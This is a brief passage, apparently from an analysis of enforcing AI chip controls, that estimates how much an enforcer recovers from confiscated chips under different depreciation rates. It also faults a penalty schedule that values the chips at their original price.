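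The enforcer would also recover less than $5 billion. The chips' value, averaged over all the possible dates of discovery, would be about $2.1 billion if δ were 0.35 and $4.2 billion if it were 0.05, and some chips might be impossible to find. The schedule lists the chips at their original price, or charges them to someone who has already sold them. Writing an owner and a date beside each loss makes this error easy to see. If the cheater is a state, the same check should include the models it has trained.
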